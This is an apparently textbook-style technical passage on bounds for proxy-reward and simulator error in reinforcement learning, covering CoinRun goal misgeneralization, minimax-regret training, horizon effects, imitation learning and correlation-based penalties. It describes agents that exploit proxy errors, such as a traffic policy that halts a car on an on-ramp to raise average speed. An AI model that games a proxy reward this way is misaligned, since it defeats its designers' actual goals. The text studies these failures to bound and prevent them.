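Suppose the leak in the two-state example occurs in deployment. The policy then spends 0.168 of its time in the rewarding state, and each step there has an expected loss of $0.99\times 0.05\times 100 = 4.95$. The product is a loss of 0.832 in normalized units, or 83.2 in total return.

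A transition error therefore doesn't affect a policy's return if the policy never reaches it, or if the affected next states have the same value. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the next observation badly but gets every policy's return right. They also warn that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. Training in a simulator has the same problem as training on a proxy reward, because the optimizer pushes the policy towards places where the return is overestimated.

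The right side of the identity is an average under an occupancy measure, just like a return. This suggests using reinforcement learning, with the simulator's error as the reward, to find the policy whose return the simulator predicts least accurately. Dann and colleagues prove a version of this in which a separate function, called a critic, replaces the value function. They then train the simulator against the policies that expose its errors. On continuous control tasks, this reduced the prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the simulator performed close to optimally in the real environment.

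Applying the weighted bound requires knowing the one-step errors, which is often the hard part. *Memphis* (2026) describes a simulated task for AI agents, built from a model's own attempt at the task in the real world, and uses the lemma to motivate that design. It gives no numerical guarantee because the one-step errors are unknown, but it separates three sources of error: departures from the facts given to the simulator, estimation errors in situations that people observed, and coverage errors in situations that nobody observed. The simulator fills in unobserved details, such as some of the shops, from assumed ranges. An agent from another model family may rely on those details more often, so the simulator can be less accurate for that agent.

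We can also use a density ratio to bound the transition error on one policy's states by the error on another's, as we did for the reward error. In Wei's bound, the transition error is multiplied by a factor proportional to $(C+1)/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $C$ is the largest density ratio between the trained and the best policy. This factor has one more power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ than the one for the reward error. Wei notes that the bound can be overly conservative, since an error in the reward may cancel an error in the transitions.

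The policy does not need to be optimal in the simulator either. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023) shows that it is enough for the policy to have little room to improve, by the simulator's estimates, in the states that an expert visits in the real environment. This avoids having to find an optimal policy in the simulator, but it requires data on which states the expert visits.

Total probability is a poor measure of error for physical simulators. If transitions are deterministic and the simulator puts a ball one millimetre from its true position, the two next-state distributions do not overlap at all, and $\varepsilon_T$ takes its maximum value of 2. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) instead measures how far the predicted state is from the true one. It assumes Lipschitz continuity, meaning that the outputs of the reward, the dynamics and the policy change by at most a constant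 multiple of any change in their inputs. With constants $L_r$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$, the difference in total return is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ is the reward error and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ the error in the predicted state. The bound requires $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)<1$. If small differences between states grow faster than the discount shrinks them, as they may when a robot loses its balance, the bound does not apply.

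Another option is to avoid simulating. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers an agent that simulates each of several candidate actions for $H$ steps, scores the outcomes and picks the best. If one-step simulation errors are at most $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$ and scoring errors at most $\varepsilon_{\text{eval}}$, the estimated value of each candidate is off by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{eval}}+\min\{1,H\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}\}$, and the regret is at most twice that. The error $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$ corresponds to $\varepsilon_T/2$. With $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}=0.05$ and 20 steps, the simulation term reaches its cap of 1, whereas the overlap argument would give $1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$. If the agent instead uses a model that predicts each candidate's value directly, with an error of at most $\varepsilon_w$, its regret is at most $2\varepsilon_w$ and no error builds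 up over steps. But $\varepsilon_w$ may be large for candidates unlike those in the training data.

### CoinRun, where the training error is zero

An agent can do perfectly on everything measured in training and still fail in deployment, as happened in the video game CoinRun. In the game, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right end. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

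*CoinRun* (2023) defines an intended reward $R$, which is 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and a second reward, which is 1 when the agent first reaches the right end. The second reward serves as the proxy $\tilde R$ here. On the training levels the coin is at the right end, so the two rewards agree and the average reward error is zero under any policy.

The layout of a level is part of the state and does not change during a run, so moving the coin changes the start states. Levels with the coin elsewhere have probability zero in training, which makes $\kappa$ infinite. The bound on the deployment error is then infinity times zero, so it does not limit that error, and more training levels of the same kind would not help.

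If we take reaching the right end as the proxy, $L$ is small because the agents do this well in the new levels, and the regret comes from the wrong objective. But the agents' training reward was the coin. If we take the coin reward as the proxy, the reward error is zero everywhere, including in deployment, and all the regret moves into $L$, even though the agents can still run and jump. The total regret is the same either way. We can therefore call the failure a wrong objective only after inferring from behaviour which reward the policy pursues.

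Langosco and colleagues test for a misgeneralized goal by comparing how likely the observed behaviour is under a mixture of agents that pursue various goals and under a mixture of arbitrary policies. A failure counts as a misgeneralized goal if the policy earns little reward but its behaviour is more likely under the mixture of goal-seeking agents. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy walking to the wrong place was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck. They note that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

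The inferred reward may not be unique either. The algorithm trains a policy and a value estimator together, and in CoinRun the estimator gave the highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of a level. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the policy ran straight through it in all 114 runs that reached it. So one training run produced two different proxies for the coin, reaching the wall in the value estimator and moving right in the policy.

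The size of the loss is less clear than the direction of the behaviour. *CoinRun* reports that a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. It says the small difference is plausibly due to skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and that the agent did not seek out the coin. An agent that does not seek the coin can still hit it by accident in many levels, so a success rate above half does not show that it learned the intended goal.

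An agent can still succeed when the bound is infinite. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment with coins placed uniformly in the rightmost 20% of each level. The resulting agent also collected coins elsewhere in the level, although it had never trained on such levels and $\kappa$ was still infinite. But in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents kept using the reward's usual location as a guide until the region in which it varied was quite large. The variety needed depends on how the network generalizes, which occupancy measures do not include.

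### Minimax-regret training

The most direct remedy is to give the informative levels more weight in training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyse when such a small share is enough. They call a level distinguishing if some proxy-optimal policy loses more than $C$ in true return there. On the other levels, every proxy-optimal policy is also optimal for the true reward. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment.

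Ordinary training on the true reward maximizes the average return over training levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can be within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, because it loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on a share $\alpha$ of the levels. In deployment, it can lose more than $\beta C$. With $\alpha=\varepsilon=0.01$, $\beta=0.5$ and $C=0.9$, the loss can exceed 0.45, which is again the fifty-fold growth from a change of start states. The theorem shows that such a policy exists but doesn't show that training finds it.

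Minimax-regret training instead minimizes the regret on the worst possible distribution of levels. If the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy has zero regret on every level, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution, including the one in deployment. This bound does not depend on $\alpha$. If the policy cannot tell the levels apart, the bound increases by the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve.

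In practice, a program called an adversary searches for training levels on which the current policy has high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. After ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the mouse went to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training levels. All the regret-based methods succeeded when that share was 1%. The strongest combination, which could edit levels and had access to the best possible return on each one, avoided the failure in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

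The weaker versions did fail at low shares, for reasons the theorem leaves out. Some adversaries could only replay levels that random sampling had already produced, so they had few or no distinguishing levels to choose from. The regret estimates were also unreliable. Without access to the best possible return, the adversary estimated regret by comparing the policy's current return on a level with the highest return achieved there so far. If the agent had never done well on a level, the estimate was small even when the true regret was large. Kakade and Langford illustrated this difficulty with a chain of states, where an agent that never reaches the goal sees nothing to improve. In a game of collecting keys to open chests, the level-editing method with these estimates did worse than ordinary training.

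The guarantee also assumes that the training reward is correct on the distinguishing levels, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that it may be wrong in such unusual cases. Minimax-regret training on a proxy reward limits $L$, the loss of proxy return in deployment, but does not change the reward error. In the example with two destinations, the policy with the smallest worst-case proxy regret still goes to X.

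## How the bound grows with the discount horizon

The discount factor determines how many steps errors can accumulate over. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is 10 steps at $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 steps at $\gamma=0.99$. For total return, the uniform bound of $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ contains one factor of the effective horizon, while the simulation lemma contains two for transition errors. Normalizing returns removes one factor from each bound, so the growth is easier to see in total returns.

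### Errors that repeat and errors that occur once

In the example with two destinations, the trained policy loses 0.5 at every step after the first, so its total regret is $0.5\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. This is 4.5 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 49.5 at $\gamma=0.99$. The normalized regret rises only from 0.45 to 0.495, so almost all of the growth comes from the same error repeating over more steps.

The loss from a reward error does not grow with the horizon if the agent visits the affected state only once. Suppose L and X are equally good and the proxy is correct in both, but it swaps the rewards for the choice in $s_0$. The true reward is 0.5 for choosing L and 0 for choosing X, so the optimizer chooses X and loses 0.5 in total, whatever the discount factor.

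In general, dividing an occupancy by $1-\gamma$ gives the expected discounted number of visits. If the error is at most $\varepsilon$ and no policy meets an erroneous state more than $m$ times in a run, the total regret of a proxy-optimal policy is at most $2m\varepsilon$. In RLHF the reward model usually scores a finished response once, so $m=1$ and a longer response does not by itself multiply the error in the score. (It can make the coverage worse, which is a separate problem.)

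A reward error therefore costs at most one horizon factor, as long as we sum over the run before bounding the advantages.

### How small differences in actions compound

A second horizon factor can appear when the designer measures the error on the reference policy's states and the trained policy visits different ones. Even if the two policies choose almost the same actions, one different action can lead to different states for the rest of the run.

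Let $d_\pi(s)=\sum_a\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that a policy spends in state $s$. Measure the distance between two distributions by half the sum of their absolute differences, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let $P_\pi(s'\mid s)$ be the probability that $\pi$ moves from $s$ to $s'$ in one step. The flow equations for two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ have the same start distribution, which cancels when we subtract one from the other. Adding and subtracting $\gamma\sum_s P_{\pi'}(s'\mid s)\,d_\pi(s)$ then gives

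$$d_{\pi'}(s')-d_\pi(s') = \gamma\sum_s P_{\pi'}(s'\mid s)\big[d_{\pi'}(s)-d_\pi(s)\big] + \gamma\sum_s\big[P_{\pi'}(s'\mid s)-P_\pi(s'\mid s)\big]d_\pi(s).$$

Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the two state occupancies. The sum with $d_{\pi'}-d_\pi$ contributes at most $\gamma\Delta$, because applying the same transitions to two distributions cannot move them further apart. The other sum contributes at most $\gamma\bar e$, where $\bar e$ is the distance between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states that $\pi$ visits. So $\Delta\le\gamma\Delta+\gamma\bar e$, and

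$$\Delta\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar e.$$

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves this lemma with matrix algebra and uses it to bound how much the return can change when the policy changes.

The example attains the bound. The reference policy and the policy that always goes to X differ only in $s_0$, where the distance between their action probabilities is 0.99. At $\gamma=0.9$ the reference policy spends 0.1 of its time in $s_0$, so the average action distance is $\bar e=0.099$ and the bound is $9\times 0.099=0.891$. This is exactly the difference between the shares of time the two policies spend in L. At $\gamma=0.99$ the average action distance falls to 0.0099 because the policies spend less of their time in $s_0$, but the distance between the state occupancies rises to 0.98 because the action taken there affects a larger share of their time.

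When the policies differ a little in every state, the lemma's bound can exceed 1 and become useless. If the action distance is at most $e$ everywhere, we can treat the change of policy as a change of transitions and use the overlap argument of Lobel and Parr. This gives the bound $\gamma e/(1-\gamma+\gamma e)$, which never exceeds 1. With $e=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it is 0.50, while the lemma gives 0.99.

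To get from states to state-action pairs, add the difference in actions within each state. The occupancy measures are then at most $\bar e/(1-\gamma)$ apart. If the reward error never exceeds $b$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy with occupancy measure $\nu$, it follows that

$$\langle\mu_{\hat\pi},|D|\rangle\le\langle\nu,|D|\rangle+\frac{b\,\bar e}{1-\gamma}.$$

In total return, the extra term is $b\bar e/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $b=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, a trained policy whose actions differ from the reference by 0.001 on average may have a total error up to 10 higher, out of a possible 100. With $\gamma=0.999$ and the same average difference, the error may be up to 1,000 higher, which is the maximum possible.

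### The same growth in imitation learning

Quadratic growth is a familiar problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the learner's actions change the states it meets next, so its errors compound and the bound on its loss grows with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result for costs between 0 and 1. If the learner disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, its extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $T^2\varepsilon$. The paper adds that the cost does grow quadratically in some problems.

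*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a calculation that explains why the loss can grow with the square of the task length $T$. The learner makes its first error at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If it never recovers, it loses the reward for all $T-t+1$ remaining steps. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the expected loss is about 0.05 for 10 steps and 4.9 for 100 steps, so the loss is about ninety times as large for a task ten times as long. At 1,000 steps the loss is about 368. Growth has slowed by then because the learner has often already made its first error.

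The discounted version has the same form as the bound above. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) gives a bound of $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average action distance, where the 2 comes from rewards ranging from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) proves a similar bound from the KL divergence between the two policies' actions and concludes that the quadratic dependence on $1/(1-\gamma)$ is unavoidable in the worst case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* constructs an environment that forces errors to compound for any learner that has only the demonstrations.

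Two conditions reduce the growth to linear, and both carry over in part to proxy rewards. Ross and colleagues assume that the learner disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the learner itself visits, and that a single mistake adds at most $u$ to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. The learner's total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\varepsilon$. In the worst case $u$ is as large as $T$, and the bound is still quadratic in $T$. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant.

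Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger that measures errors on the learner's own states. It runs the current policy, records what the expert would have done in each state it visits, adds these records to all the earlier data, and trains again. The number of rounds needed grows almost linearly with the task's length. For a proxy reward, the equivalent step is to check the reward in the states that the trained policy visits. The regret identity contains the trained policy's error under its own occupancy measure, so this check needs no change of measure and the action differences drop out of that term. The best policy's error would still need a change of measure.

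### Coverage at greater depth

Average action distance can be small even when density ratios are very large. Suppose that any action other than moving forward leads to a dead end. A policy that always moves forward reaches depth $k$ every time. If the reference policy moves forward with probability $1/2$ at each step, it reaches depth $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$, so the density ratio is $2^k$, or 1,024 at depth 10. Only about one reference run in a million reaches depth 20.

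Suppose the path ends in a state at depth 10 where the agent stays, and the proxy is off by 1 in that state and correct elsewhere. At $\gamma=0.9$, the average error in the reference data is 0.00034. The forward policy spends 0.35 of its discounted time in the final state, so its average error is 0.35. If the reference policy resembles the forward policy more closely, the ratio grows more slowly with depth but still becomes large. For a reference policy that moves forward with probability 0.9, the ratio is 2.9 at depth 10 and about 38,000 at depth 100.

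The discount factor does not affect the ratio at a given depth, but it determines how much weight the deep states get. If the path never ends, the average squared ratio is $(1-\gamma)\sum_k(2\gamma)^k$, which is infinite for every $\gamma\ge 1/2$, so the chi-squared bound is vacuous. The KL divergence between the state occupancies is $\gamma\ln 2/(1-\gamma)$, which grows only linearly with the horizon, from 6.2 at $\gamma=0.9$ to 69 at $\gamma=0.99$. Both KL values are too large for a useful bound.

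Depth alone does not cause this growth. In the example with two destinations, the occupancies of X are $\gamma$ and $0.01\gamma$, so the ratio is 100 for any discount factor. The policies differ in only one decision, however long they stay in X. Coverage can also remain good over many decisions if different routes lead to the same states. Suppose the agent passes through a row of rooms, each with two doors to the next room. The reference policy picks doors at random and the trained policy always picks the left one. They visit every room equally often, and the density ratio for a room and its left door is 2 at every depth. Only the ratio for complete runs grows exponentially, since a run of 20 left doors has probability 1 under the trained policy and $2^{-20}$ under the reference policy.

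### When the data contain only total rewards

The ratio for complete runs matters if people judge a whole run instead of each step. The designer then fits a proxy whose rewards add up to the right total on the reference policy's runs, and individual rewards may be wrong in ways that cancel. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the exponential ratio is unnecessary here. They consider tasks with $H$ steps and no discount. Let $D(\tau)$ be the sum of the reward errors along a run $\tau$, with each error between $-1$ and 1, and let $C$ be the largest density ratio between a policy $\pi$ and the reference policy at any single step. Their change-of-trajectory-measure lemma states that, up to a constant factor,

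$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}|D(\tau)|\lesssim\sqrt{H^3\,C\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[D(\tau)^2]}.$$

The usual change of measure would use the density ratio for complete runs in place of $H^3C$. With 20 rooms, that ratio is about a million and $H^3C$ is 16,000. With 10 rooms, the ratio is 1,024 and $H^3C$ is 2,000, so the lemma gives the smaller bound only in longer tasks. The unstated constant could increase the length required.

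The proof uses the Markov property, which says that, given the current state, what happened before it is independent of what happens after it. Errors before and after the state therefore cannot be coordinated to cancel. In the rooms, suppose that the proxy is 1 too high for the left door of the first room and 1 too low for the right door. Later errors depend only on later rooms and doors, so they cannot compensate for the first choice, and the error shows up in the totals. More precisely, if the total error is small on the reference policy's runs, then at any state that the policy visits often, neither the sum of errors before it nor the sum after it can vary much. States where these sums do vary must be rare under the reference policy, and they can be at most $C$ times as common under $\pi$. On runs that avoid these states, the sums are nearly fixed at every step, so the total is small too.

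Some errors cancel on every run, such as a constant overestimate in the first room followed by an equal underestimate in the second. These errors are shaping terms, which cancel in the regret identity, so they cannot be detected from the data and do not need to be.

Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from total rewards is statistically no harder than learning from step-by-step rewards, up to powers of $H$. This result is less helpful for language models. If the state is the text so far, two runs that diverge never share a later state, so the step-level ratio equals the run-level ratio, as Jia and colleagues point out for token-level training. The lemma is more useful in settings such as robotics, where many routes lead to the same state.

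The horizon also enters bounds based on comparisons between pairs of runs. Jia and colleagues assume that people prefer one run to another with a probability that depends on the difference in total reward (the Bradley–Terry model). Their error bound then contains the factor $V_{\max}e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest total reward. This factor is 7.4 if the total is at most 1, and about 5 billion if the total can reach 10. The factor becomes so large because people would prefer a run that is better by 10 in 99.995% of comparisons, so the comparisons contain almost no information about how much better it is. If total rewards grow with the length of the task, the factor grows exponentially with that length.

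### Comparing the horizon factors

The table shows how much different errors of 0.001 can cost in total return when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| Source of the difference | Formula | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward error in states visited at most once | $2\varepsilon$ | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Reward error at every step | $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
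| Transition error, same policy in two environments | tight simulation lemma | 0.045 | 4.7 | 333 |
| Average action distance, two policies in one environment | $\bar e/(1-\gamma)^2$ | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Largest possible total return | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

A reward error of 0.001 at every step reduces the return by at most 0.2% of its largest possible value, whatever the horizon. The same error in transitions or actions reduces the return by about 1% or less at a horizon of 10, but may eliminate a third or all of it at a horizon of 1,000.

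The loss from errors in learned values also tends to grow with two factors of the horizon, but the bound depends on the algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues, in their work on policy gradients, compare several methods that fit values by averaging over data. For conservative policy iteration, the small-step algorithm of Kakade and Langford, the loss is of order $D_\infty\epsilon_1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon_1$ is the average error and $D_\infty$ is the largest density ratio between an optimal policy and the data. For the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update by how much it changes the policy's actions, the corresponding term is $\sqrt{D_\infty\epsilon_{\text{approx}}/(1-\gamma)^3}$, where $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is a squared error. With a typical error of 0.001, a density ratio of 100 and $\gamma=0.99$, the formulas give 1,000 and 10. This comparison is rough because the two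 methods define their errors differently and the formulas omit constants, but the square root clearly makes the bound less sensitive to poor coverage.

### Planning with a shorter horizon

If errors add up over the horizon, a designer might train with a smaller discount factor than the one that defines the goal. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, study this for an agent that estimates transition probabilities from data and plans as if the estimates were correct. The goal uses an evaluation discount $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ and the agent plans with $\gamma\le\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and the agent knows them. With $n$ samples of each state-action pair, the loss in total return is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

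$$R_{\max}\Big[\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big]+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

The bracketed term is the largest loss that ignoring distant rewards can cause, and it shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The square-root term bounds the loss from errors in the estimated transitions. It grows with $\gamma$ because the two horizon factors grow, and so does $|\Pi_\gamma|$, the number of policies that could be optimal for some transition probabilities. At $\gamma=0$ only the immediate reward matters, so there is one such policy (if there are no ties). Near $\gamma=1$ almost any policy could be optimal. With 10 states and 2 actions, the number rises from 1 to at least 256 out of 1,024. A planner that chooses among more policies is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of noise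 in the data, just as a statistical model with too many parameters overfits.

The formula predicts the right shape, but its bound is too loose to be useful at this scale. With 10 states, 2 actions, 50 samples of each state-action pair, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}=0.99$ and 90% confidence, the bound is above 99 at every planning discount, while the largest possible loss is 100.

The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of that size and planned from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions, also estimating the rewards from those runs. The average best planning discount was far below the evaluation discount of 0.99 and rose with more data. Similarly, for a search algorithm in a larger problem, the best search depth increased with the number of simulated runs. Choosing the planning discount by testing each candidate on held-out data came close to the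 best fixed choice at every sample size. Random environments have little long-term structure, so a short horizon may lose less reward there than in tasks that require a long sequence of correct steps. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) identifies properties of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss when the model is accurate.

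For reward error the conclusion is different. Suppose that the transitions are correct and the proxy is never off by more than $e$. The policy $\hat\pi$ maximizes the proxy at the planning discount. Shortening the horizon from $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ to $\gamma$ lowers the true return of $\pi^*$ by at most the bracket above. At the planning discount, $\hat\pi$ loses at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$ by the uniform bound. Going back to the evaluation discount can only raise the return of $\hat\pi$, since rewards are not negative. Adding these up gives

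$$\text{Loss}\le\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}}-\frac{R_{\max}-2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $2e<R_{\max}$, the subtracted term grows with $\gamma$, so the bound is smallest at $\gamma=\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. Each unit increase in the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ adds $2e$ to the bound for reward error and removes $R_{\max}$ for rewards that a shorter horizon would ignore. With $R_{\max}=1$, $e=0.01$ and $\gamma_{\text{eval}}=0.99$, the bound is 2 at a planning discount of 0.99, 51 at 0.98 and about 90 at 0.9. If $2e\ge R_{\max}$, the bound is useless because it is at least as large as the highest possible return at every planning discount.

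A shorter horizon can still help in a particular environment. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5 immediately and then nothing, while another never gives any reward but has a proxy reward of 0.01 at every step after the first. With $\gamma=0.99$ the worthless option has a proxy value of 0.99, so the agent takes it. With $\gamma=0.9$ its proxy value is 0.09, so the agent takes the 0.5. But if the 0.01 per step were real, planning at 0.9 would lose 0.49, measured at $\gamma=0.99$. The proxy is the same whether or not the 0.01 is real, so the designer cannot use it to choose the discount.

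A shorter horizon can improve the guarantee only if the error or the coverage gets worse with depth. Let $e_k$ be a limit on the average error at step $k$ for both the trained and the best policy. The same argument gives a loss of at most

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}}-\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k(R_{\max}-2e_k).$$

Steps with $e_k$ below $R_{\max}/2$ favour a longer planning horizon, and steps with larger errors favour a shorter one. On the path where coverage doubles at every step, suppose the limit on the error starts at 0.001 and doubles at each step until it reaches 1. The limit passes one half at step 9. The bound is smallest at a planning discount of about 0.82, but is still 96 out of 100 there because the agent has no guarantee beyond the first few steps. A designer with such a poor proxy would gain much more from data at greater depth than from shortening the horizon.

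If the designer infers the reward from an expert's behaviour, the reward error can also depend on the planning discount. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a bound with one term for the error in the inferred reward and another for planning with the wrong discount. It finds that, with little expert data, a discount below the true one can produce policies closer to the expert's. To capture this effect, the bound for uniform error needs an $e$ that falls as $\gamma$ falls. Halving the effective horizon then improves that bound only if $R_{\max}-2e$ more than doubles, which requires $e$ at the full horizon to exceed $R_{\max}/4$.

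A single discount for the whole environment is also a crude choice if the errors are concentrated in a few places. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets a separate planning horizon for each state, according to the largest cumulative error of the transition model around it. The method learns these errors from experience, and policy learning was significantly more efficient with it than with the baselines. An agent can observe transition errors by comparing its predictions with what happens next. Errors in a proxy reward are harder to locate this way because the agent never observes the true reward.

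## Training a policy with the bound as a penalty

A designer can also train a policy to maximize a lower bound on the true return instead of the proxy return. The objective is usually the proxy return minus a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues derive such an objective from a single number, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the reference policy's data.

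### Correlated proxies

To compare the two rewards, subtract the reference policy's average from each and divide by the standard deviation, both taken under the reference occupancy measure $\nu$:

$$Z = \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}, \qquad \tilde Z = \frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}.$$

Laidlaw and colleagues call $\tilde R$ an $r$-correlated proxy if $Z\tilde Z$ has average $r>0$ under $\nu$. This excludes rewards unrelated to the goal, but it does not limit the error where the reference policy never goes. They argue that designers usually imagine ordinary behaviour and choose a reward that tracks the goal there. In their traffic simulator, average speed is the proxy for commute time. A policy trained on speed stopped an autonomous car on the on-ramp, which let the highway traffic flow freely while the cars behind it on the ramp waited indefinitely.

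A small squared error on the data implies a high correlation. If the average of $D^2$ under $\nu$ is at most $\epsilon\sigma_R^2$, then $r\ge 1-\epsilon$. In the example with two destinations, the average squared error is 0.009 and $\sigma_R^2$ is 0.0243, so $\epsilon = 0.37$. The correlation is therefore at least 0.63, and its true value is 0.82.

### From correlation to a guarantee

Let $g$ be a policy's gain in true return over the reference policy, in units of $\sigma_R$, and let $\tilde g$ be its gain in proxy return, in units of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. These are the averages of $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ under the policy's occupancy measure. If the reference policy sometimes visits everything that $\pi$ visits, then

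$$g \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\nu)}\Big).$$

The proof uses $\tilde Z - rZ$, the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Its average under $\nu$ is zero and its variance is $1 + r^2 - 2r\cdot r = 1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz change of measure, its average under $\mu_\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. That average equals $\tilde g - rg$, so rearranging the inequality gives the theorem.

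Maximizing the right side is the same as maximizing

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\nu)}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

The reference policy has no gain and no penalty, so its bound is zero. The best policy under this objective therefore has a bound of at least zero, so it earns at least as much true return as the reference policy. The penalty weakens as the correlation $r$ rises and disappears at $r=1$.

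Despite the factor $1/r$ in the bound, the limit on the guaranteed gain shrinks as the correlation $r$ falls. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the bound can never exceed $\frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The coefficient of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 0.52 at $r=0.82$ but only 0.05 at $r=0.1$.

The guarantee is relative to the reference policy, so it limits regret only if that policy is good. If the reference policy is within $\epsilon\sigma_R$ of the best true return, so is any policy whose bound is at least zero.

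### The penalty in the example

The proxy-optimal policy always goes to X. Its proxy return rises from 0.4545 to 0.9, a gain of 2.81 standard deviations, and its chi-squared divergence is 89.1. With $r=0.82$, the theorem gives

$$g \ge \frac{1}{0.82}\big(2.81 - 5.41\big) = -3.17.$$

The true return falls from 0.4455 to 0, which is 2.86 standard deviations, so the bound is close to the actual loss.

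Training on the penalized objective prevents this loss. The theorem sets $\lambda$ to 0.091. Each percentage point of probability that the policy moves from L to X raises its proxy return by 0.0045 but raises the penalty by 0.0087. Moving probability from X to L is worse, because it lowers the proxy return and also raises the penalty. The penalized optimum is therefore the reference policy, which goes to X 1% of the time. Training leaves the true return unchanged, although always going to L would raise it to 0.45.

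No other weight does better, because above about 0.047 the optimum is the reference policy, and below it the optimum is always X. The proxy gain and the penalty both grow in proportion to the distance moved, so no weight leads to a small step in either direction.

The method can improve on a reference policy when the proxy has smaller errors and the data cover the better policy. Suppose the reference policy goes to L or X with equal probability and the proxy reward in X is 0.1, which makes the correlation 0.99. The optimal policy under the penalty always goes to L, with a guaranteed gain of 0.73 standard deviations and an actual gain of 0.90.

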